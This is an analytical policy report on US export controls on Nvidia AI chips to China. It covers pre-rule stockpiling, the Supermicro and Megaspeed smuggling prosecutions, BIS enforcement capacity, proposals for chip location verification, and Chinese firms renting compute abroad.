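In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of this was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, according to Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). ByteDance, which had 10,000 Nvidia processors, also ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024. Data Center Dynamics attributed the buying to fears that the Biden administration would restrict the A800 too.

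Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, telling Qian (2023) in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that large internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centers and often order many months ahead.

Nvidia's accounts partly support this. The company billed customers in China and Hong Kong $4.03 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2023, three and a half times as much as a year earlier. But its worldwide revenue had tripled, so China's share rose only from 19 to 22 percent. Most of the growth would probably have come without any threat of new rules. However, Nvidia had trouble meeting demand that year, so a rush of Chinese orders could have increased its backlog without adding much to revenue.

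The US government announced its new rule on October 17, 2023, to take effect a month later. By then, the big Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024. Nvidia was trying to deliver some of these before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2023). On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data center chips applied immediately. Nvidia received no licenses for them, and its billings in China fell by more than half the next quarter, to $1.95 billion. Most of the chips ordered for 2024 presumably never arrived, at least not directly from Nvidia.

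### The H20 in early 2025

*Whack-a-Chip* warned in November 2024 that talk of restricting the H20 could set off more stockpiling, and it soon did. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. That was nearly as much as the $17.1 billion Nvidia had billed in China for all products in its previous fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*.

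Stockpiling explains only part of this demand. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released AI models that were cheap to run, and the H20 suits that work. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* repeats Reuters' finding that demand for DeepSeek's models drove the surge. The requested delivery dates are better evidence that buyers feared a cutoff. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. They had begun preparing in 2024 for a cutoff.

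Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s between January 27 and April 9, 2025, when the government began to require a license. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The three figures add up to $15.1 billion, which makes Liu's figure for the orders credible.

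So the buyers got less than a third of what they had ordered. At about $12,000 each, $4.6 billion buys about 380,000 chips, which would last four to five months at a million a year. The buyers would have needed some of those chips anyway during the almost two and a half months that deliveries took. The rush therefore gave them roughly two months of extra supply, or less if DeepSeek had raised their normal needs. Later sales added little, since Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20 sales under the August 2025 licenses.

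### How long the compliant chips stayed on sale

Nvidia needed much less time to respond to each rule than the government needed to respond to each chip.

| | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule | October 7, 2022 | October 17, 2023 |
| Compliant chip available | November 2022 | By February 2024 |
| Time from rule to chip | 1 month | 4 months |
| License requirement for the chip | October 23, 2023 | April 9, 2025 |
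| Time from chip to license requirement | 11 months | 14 months |

The H800 reached the market in about March 2023, so it had only about seven months before the next rule. The February 2024 date for the H20 is when, according to Fortune (2024), Nvidia's chief financial officer confirmed that the company had started shipping chips that needed no license. Nvidia's annual report describes the volumes as small. The H20 had about a year, counting from mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

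The A800 came out faster partly because Nvidia had to change only the chip's links to other chips. The government had also told Nvidia on August 26, 2022, that the A100 was affected. In each round, a compliant chip was on sale for more than three quarters of the time between one restriction and the next.

The period when Nvidia could sell the A800 without a license almost exactly matches four of its fiscal quarters. In those quarters it billed customers in China and Hong Kong $9.3 billion, including for gaming cards and other products. China accounted for 14 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the fiscal year to January 2024, or about $6.7 billion, and a mid-single-digit percentage in the final quarter of that year, or about $0.9 billion. Subtracting that quarter leaves an estimated data center revenue from China of roughly $5.7 billion for the nine months before the new rule.

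In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that sales of the newly restricted products to China and the other affected countries had made up 20 to 25 percent of data center revenue. For the same nine months, this comes to a similar amount, between $5.8 billion and $7.3 billion.

The H20 brought in far more. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates of about a million chips sold in 2024, for around $12 billion. With the $4.6 billion from early 2025, the total is close to $17 billion.

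Sales figures based on billing addresses understate how much Chinese companies buy. When Nvidia later classified its customers by headquarters, its China revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2025 was $25.0 billion, about 46% more than the $17.1 billion it had billed there.

### Chipmaking equipment

China also bought machines to make its own chips. A Bank of America analysis covered four of the largest equipment makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, and ASML of the Netherlands. China's share of their revenue rose from 17 percent at the end of 2022 to 41 percent in early 2024, according to NBC DFW. Wccftech's *ASML, AMAT Among Firms That Sold Record $26 Billion Chip Equipment* reported that sales of chipmaking equipment to China reached a record $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024.

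Dutch trade figures drew the most direct accusation of stockpiling. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon and cost tens of millions of euros each, so a few dozen extra can noticeably change a country's trade figures. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said Beijing was buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up." TrendForce attributes 26.3 percent of ASML's 2023 sales of €27.6 billion, or about €7.3 billion, to China.

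China was also buying equipment for new factories that would make the older kinds of chips found in cars, telecommunications and power equipment, which TrendForce gives as the main cause of the surge. Applied Materials earned 43 percent of its revenue in China between February and April 2024, up 22 percentage points from a year earlier. KrASIA's *US chip equipment makers rely on China for 40% of sales* attributes much of the growth at Applied Materials and Lam to machines for older chips, which the controls did not restrict. Sales totals don't show how much of this equipment companies bought early and how much they would have bought anyway.

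*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that from 2022 to 2024 four of the five leading equipment makers earned 45 percent of their China revenue from companies that the United States now restricts. The committee classified companies by their current status, so the figure includes some sales made before the restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that Lam's China revenue fell 10 percent to $1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024. Earlier stockpiling and the December 2024 controls may each explain part of the fall.

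### What BIS does about it

BIS can prevent last-minute stockpiling by making a restriction effective immediately. Its October 2023 notice to Nvidia cut the warning from a month to six days. The notice covered only data center chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, so the restriction on the RTX 4090 gaming card still did not take effect until November 17. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* contrasted the accelerated restriction with giving companies extra time to ship.

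The notice made the published rule unreliable. Two days after sending it, BIS published the rule in the Federal Register with the original effective date. A distributor who read only the official text would have thought it lawful to ship Nvidia's A800s for another three weeks. The public learned otherwise from Nvidia's securities filing, which Export Compliance Daily reported on. The notice, which went to a single company, also involved no public comment.

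It is hard for BIS to seek public comment on a rule and still act quickly, because publishing a draft gives buyers a firm reason to stockpile before the rule takes effect. Interim final rules avoid this by taking effect before BIS responds to comments, but those comments can then improve only the next rule. Nvidia had sold the A800 for most of a year before BIS answered the comments on the October 2022 rule.

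An immediate restriction also leaves somebody with unsold goods, as one left Nvidia with H20s in 2025. A vendor that expects such restrictions may choose not to build stock for China. That would reduce stockpiling, but it would also discourage sales that the government intends to allow.

Exempting goods already in transit is a fairer compromise. The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS issued it, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that shipments already on their way had until December 21 to arrive. This protects exporters whose cargo is at sea without letting buyers place new orders. The December 2024 rule was more generous to memory buyers because its grace period covered shipments that had not yet left.

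None of these measures stops companies from stockpiling when a restriction is only rumored, which is when they placed the largest orders. On November 12, 2026, a week before the latest rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. They feared that a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead to tighter controls. A reservation protects a company less than chips in a warehouse, because a later rule can forbid the data center from providing the service.

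### How long a stockpile stays useful

Stockpiled chips keep working, but the performance gap between them and newer chips grows. By total processing performance, one of Nvidia's B200s, announced in March 2024, equals about seven A800s. The 100,000 A800s that Chinese companies ordered for 2023 therefore have about the same arithmetic capacity as 14,000 B200s. It takes only a little over two H800s to equal one B200. Nvidia also said in late 2023 that it would release data center chips more often, which shortens the useful life of any stockpile.

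A stockpile of older chips falls behind newer ones less in running models than in training them. It takes 15 H20s to match a B200's arithmetic speed but only two to match its memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can generate text. The 380,000 or so H20s from early 2025 equal about 25,000 B200s in arithmetic speed and 190,000 in memory speed. Going by these specifications, a stockpile probably helps a company compete in training the largest models for two or three years, and in running models for longer.

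A stockpile's value depends partly on what else its owner can buy. An American company would replace an A800 once newer chips did the same work with less electricity and space, while a Chinese company that can't buy those chips has reason to keep it. Stockpiled memory is useful as long as someone makes processors that use it, and in 2024 Chinese companies were hoarding a type that was already two generations old. Chipmaking machines stay useful longest, because each can produce new chips for many years if its owner can get spare parts and repairs.

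## Smuggling through resellers and third countries

Chinese buyers who miss the last legal shipment of a chip can turn to smugglers. Typically, a company in a country where the chip needs no license buys it openly, poses as the final user and sends it on to China. In the largest cases, the chips traveled inside data center servers, which usually hold eight AI chips each.

The most detailed account of how this works comes from a prosecution in New York. In March 2026 the US government charged three men with conspiring to divert servers that Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company, builds around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads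 guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive.

### The route of a diverted server

The alleged scheme described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* started with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment only as "Company-1", to order the servers as if for their own company.

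Supermicro had to approve each sale, so the defendants and Company-1 prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments and began audits. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

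Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. Those shipments would probably have been legal if Company-1 had been the final user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license.

In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas alleged that workers in American warehouses had disguised chips by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently invented brand, "Sandkyan", and that the exporters had declared the goods as ordinary computer parts. A Houston businessman pleaded guilty in the same investigation to his part in exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending 400 A100s to China, partly through a company registered as a real estate business.

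Smugglers can charge well above the American price. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for up to $489,000, about 50 percent more than in the United States. At that markup, the people along the route share about $160,000 per server.

Some of the final buyers are public institutions. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 per chip. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts, and most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry.

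### What the inspectors saw

Company-1 still had to account for the servers it no longer had. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled its rented warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers that looked like Supermicro's machines. Supermicro audited one of the warehouses in August 2025.

The Commerce Department planned its own check for December 2025, in which officials would visit the buyer to see whether the goods were at the location listed in the export papers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers, put the stickers on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

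An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list would probably miss this, but switching on a few servers would expose it. The warehouse should also have raised questions, since a genuine cloud company has little reason to leave such expensive equipment in boxes for months.

Supermicro says that it is not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its rules. Fox News reported that the company put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the men had deceived the company too. The charges partly support him, because much of the alleged deception was aimed at Supermicro's compliance staff, although one of the men accused of it sat on the company's board.

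Company-1's purchases from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion. News reports on the case often give that total as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

### The charges against Shuwei Shao

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors replaced the original indictment with a broader one, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, and connects the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

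Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipment of those servers to China, using his own companies to hide who the buyers were. They also say one customer was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. If they can prove this, the case will fit the official purpose of the controls much better than most smuggling cases.

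Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes how the men allegedly got around Supermicro's checks. Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in about late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order would have totaled more than 8,000 chips. In July 2025, Liaw allegedly urged Shao by text to order another 256 servers.

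Shao and Chang remain fugitives, so Liaw is the only one of the three awaiting trial. Shao is probably in China, and when the charges were announced, it was unclear whether he had a lawyer. Sun took part in some of the conversations, so his testimony could matter at Liaw's trial. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of involvement (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

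### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys AI chips for data centers in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. US rules allowed it to rent to Chinese companies until November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's chief executive.

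Thairath Online reported, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips.

Under the headquarters test, Megaspeed would have needed a license for these chips if its ultimate parent was in China. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia had looked into Megaspeed before selling to it. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its unclear ownership had raised serious concerns, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

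The US investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Jensen Huang said this was because Megaspeed would not open some of its boxes, Fortune reported. Also in June, BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

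By then Megaspeed had most of its chips. Crypto News Navigator, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the company made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, the compliance date of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The $510 million worth of servers that Company-1 allegedly diverted also date from the last weeks before that deadline, and both companies seem to have rushed to buy before it. Megaspeed kept receiving chips even though the Commerce Department had been investigating it since the previous year.

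Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had imported far more chips than it appeared to be using. Megaspeed called the report misleading. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 23, 2025 statement in which the company said that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

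The earlier inspections are weak evidence in Megaspeed's favor. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit, which it probably would not have done if the visit had settled the matter. A physical count also proves little if some of the servers could be dummies, as is alleged here. The new count would be more convincing if the chips were also verified electronically and someone independent of Megaspeed published the results.

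Nvidia's statements are hard to reconcile. In November 2026 it said investigators had "debunked" the diversion claims the year before, although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed that same year. In early December Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had not developed evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but would "get to the bottom" of it. He also testified that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at its "customer's customer's customer". That describes the Company-1 case fairly well, since Nvidia sold chips to Supermicro, which sold servers to Company-1. It is a weaker defense in the Megaspeed case, because Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed itself.

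The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six apparent affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Other departments had wanted the listing for months, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the delay on Commerce, which "has the pen". In principle, a majority of the interagency committee can add a company, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to get spare parts and updates but does not bring back any chips that have gone to China.

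### Singapore's investigations

Singapore does not directly enforce American export controls, so its police have to rely on domestic law. In October 2025 they confirmed to CNBC that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of that law, Newsio reported. China Money Network describes the suspected offenses as corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. The police detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but later released her. The Ministry of Home Affairs said it had not investigated her over alleged ties to China. Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence that Megaspeed had broken the rules.

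Singapore had already used fraud law in February 2025, when it charged three men with deceiving suppliers about the final users of servers that went to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). In such cases, prosecutors only have to prove that the buyer lied to the supplier, not that the servers reached China. But fraud law does not apply if the buyer tells the supplier the truth and the supplier sells anyway.

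Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years, which led to exaggerated suspicions of smuggling. These figures are based on where customers receive their invoices. Nvidia says that shipments to customers in Singapore made up only 2 percent of its revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The gap between invoiced revenue and shipments does not measure smuggling, because multinational companies often handle invoices in Singapore for data centers elsewhere.

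### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is very wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Grunewald and Fist worked from reports about individual smuggling networks and other indirect evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling had gone unreported.

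C4ADS used a stricter method in 2026, counting only chips and shipments that appear in documents. Besides the 56 chips bought by universities, it identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 each, about the price of one server. C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

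The New York case suggests how much they may understate it. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers would contain about 15,000 chips, and all of Company-1's purchases would contain about 74,000. All the purchases and shipments that C4ADS identified are worth only about 3 percent of what Company-1 allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

| Basis | Period | Approximate number of chips |
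|---|---|---|
| University purchases found by C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 |
| Alleged diversion through Company-1 | Late April to mid-May 2025 | 15,000 |
| All of Company-1's purchases from Supermicro | 2024 and 2025 | 74,000 |
| CNAS estimate for all smuggling | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

If the charges are true, the low end of the CNAS range looks implausible, at least for 2025, because Company-1 alone would have exceeded it within a month. The median of 140,000 chips a year is harder to test. Reaching it would take about four networks that each bought as many chips as Company-1 did in an average year, and prosecutors have so far described only one network of that size in detail.

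Even the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would be a large addition to China's legal supply. If all of them were H100s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 940,000 H20s, almost as many as analysts think Nvidia sold in 2024. Some were older and slower A100s, however, so the real total would be lower.

Nvidia has long disputed that large-scale smuggling takes place. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that there was no evidence of any diversion, and noted that the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. That is true of a full rack of Blackwell chips, but a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, which a courier can handle. Nvidia has also argued that building a data center from smuggled products makes little sense because the company services and supports only authorized ones. The lack of support probably raises the cost of smuggled chips, but Chinese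 buyers have been paying high markups for them, so they evidently expect to manage without Nvidia's help.

### BIS's inspectors and the threat of prison

BIS has few people to look for diverted chips. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees for all export controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Grunewald and Fist noted that one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the agency's budget from $191 million to about $235 million for 2026, which is less than half the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

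BIS relies heavily on sellers to check their customers. In May 2025 it published a list of warning signs for sales of advanced chips. They include a customer that bought no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, an unclear final address, and a data center without enough power, cooling or space to run the equipment. BIS also advises sellers to check who owns the customer and when it was founded. A company that ignores such signs may be liable, because "knowledge" under US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

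Megaspeed was founded after October 2022, and its ownership was unclear. Nvidia approved it long before BIS published its list of warning signs, but noticing these two facts took no special expertise. Company-1 allegedly forged leases to pass the kind of check on data center space that BIS recommends.

FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, concludes that the industry's ability to police itself is limited. The evidence is somewhat more mixed. Supermicro's compliance staff placed holds on Company-1, and they stopped direct sales to Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did. According to prosecutors, the holds failed because people inside Supermicro who wanted the sales worked to undo them.

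Conspiring to violate the export control act is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, BIS can fine a company about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In November 2026, Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. They also reported an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases, not just those involving chips.

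These penalties probably deter employees of American companies more than anyone else. A broker in China risks little as long as he stays there, and he may treat a seized shipment as a business expense.

### Making chips report their location

Some members of Congress want AI chips to have location verification so that diversion is easier to detect. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in an October letter he cited Megaspeed as "yet another case of diversion" (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). As introduced, the bill would give Commerce six months to require a way to verify the location of every export-controlled AI chip before it leaves the country. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce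 it.

Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data center, and a fake signal can fool the receiver. Most proposals instead measure how long the chip takes to reply over a network. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

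The landmark then calculates how far away the chip can be at most:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 150 kilometers between sender and receiver. If a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in a nearby Malaysian data center and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take 20 or more, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber and cables rarely run straight.

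Because a smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, he can make a chip in China look farther from Singapore than it is, but not closer. Relaying the messages through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the signal still has to reach the chip in China and return. A dummy server would fail immediately because it has no key to sign the reply with.

The method has several weaknesses, though. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. If the chip takes 20 milliseconds to sign and the landmark can't safely subtract that time, the possible distance grows by 3,000 kilometers, which is enough to include southern China. The check also works badly near China's border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers away, so a landmark there would need replies within about a millisecond to rule out a chip in China.

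A more serious attack would be to extract the chip's secret key, which would let a cheap computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Protecting keys in hardware makes this difficult, but a buyer with the chip and a well-equipped laboratory can keep trying. Somebody could also tamper with a landmark or misreport its location.

Smugglers could probably evade the check most easily by disconnecting the chips, since a data center in China can train models without any outside connection. The landmark would get no response, but this wouldn't prove smuggling, because chips that are broken, in storage or in a secure facility don't respond either. BIS would need to limit how long a chip may go without responding, and send inspectors to visit the owners of chips that exceed the limit. Even so, the check would help its few inspectors decide where to look, and they could have asked about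 Company-1's servers within weeks.

Nvidia has opposed making such features compulsory, especially any that would let someone disable a chip remotely, because it believes they would create security holes and damage trust in American products. A location check does not require the ability to disable a chip. In December 2025 Nvidia was reported to have built location software, based partly on network delay, but installation was optional, so customers who intend to smuggle chips would presumably not install it.

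Even a compulsory check would not detect a company in Shanghai that rents a server in Malaysia.

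## Foreign subsidiaries and computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without bringing them to China. A subsidiary in Singapore can buy the chips and run them in Malaysia. The company can also pay for remote access, using chips over a network while they stay in someone else's data center. The October 2022 rule stopped neither practice because it applied to chips bound for China. BIS restricted purchases by subsidiaries a year later, but left that restriction in doubt from May 2025 to May 2026. It did not restrict large-scale renting until November 2026.

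### The headquarters test and a year of doubt

The headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide, took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS put it in section 744.23 of its regulations, which deals with particular uses and users, and applied it to both tiers of entry 3A090.

According to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the headquarters test for 3A090.a chips, the more powerful tier, to section 742.6 in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a worldwide license requirement for those chips in the same section. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left the older headquarters test in a provision that BIS had just set aside.

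Suppose Tencent's Singapore subsidiary had ordered B200s for a Malaysian data center in the summer of 2025. Under the 2023 rule, the seller would have needed a license because Tencent is Chinese. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, shipping to Malaysia did not in itself require one. In 2025, the seller could have argued that the only provision requiring a license was one that BIS had promised not to enforce. The law was clearer for the slower 3A090.b chips, where this argument failed because BIS had left the test for Chinese buyers in its old provision.

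The argument was always weak, because BIS had suspended the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements and the headquarters test was 14 months older than that rule. But exporters kept asking whether the test still applied, and Morrison Foerster also describes a lack of clarity about which older policies had survived. On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the May 2025 announcement, BIS confirmed that it still enforced the 2023 requirement.

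The guidance let bona fide data center operators keep using and servicing their equipment "until further notice". BIS also pointed companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, so it probably suspected that some had shipped chips without a license. No public figure shows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration designed the AI Diffusion Rule to deal with subsidiaries, smugglers and foreign data centers together by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could receive. The rule divided countries into three groups and restricted buyers in each group to a different degree.

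| Group | Examples | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Japan, Taiwan, Norway, United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Most other countries | Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Poland | National cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap for a country in the middle group was about 49,900 H100s. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without it counting toward the cap.

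Large data center operators could get around the cap by applying for one of two kinds of authorization, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A company from an allied country could get a "universal" authorization to build data centers around the world if it kept at least three quarters of its computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group. Companies from the middle group could apply for a "national" authorization, which covered one country and allowed about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027.

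These limits would have affected renting only indirectly. A cap on Malaysia's chips also limits how much computing power Malaysian data centers can rent out, but the cap is the same whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or ByteDance.

The rule's control on model weights targeted training abroad more directly. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers had not published the weights. A Chinese company that trained such a model on American chips in Malaysia would have needed a US license to bring the weights to China. It could have avoided the requirement by publishing them, as many Chinese developers do anyway.

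Chip and AI executives said the AI diffusion rule would hold back development, and European Union officials worried about their access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Washington had put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group, so a cloud company could expand freely in Germany but not in Poland. When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. It made the announcement on the day the president arrived in Saudi Arabia, a middle-group country that wanted many chips.

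The complaint about allies seems fair, since the rule limited both Portugal and Malaysia to reach China. But BIS took 18 months to produce the replacement it had promised, and during that time Chinese companies could legally use as much computing power as foreign data centers would rent to them.

### Who rented what

The best-documented deals involve Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI. Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, got access to more than 2,000 B200s in Nscale's Norwegian data center, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Selling Spring those chips would have required a license under the headquarters test. Spring rented them instead, and its payments made up 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

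Nscale has since signed larger deals. The Financial Times put its leases to Chinese companies at about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one lease, Tencent is to use about 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Indonesia. The deals are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), so the total probably includes computing power that the customers don't have yet.

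In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips owned by Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company. The next month, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company that used to work in marketing.

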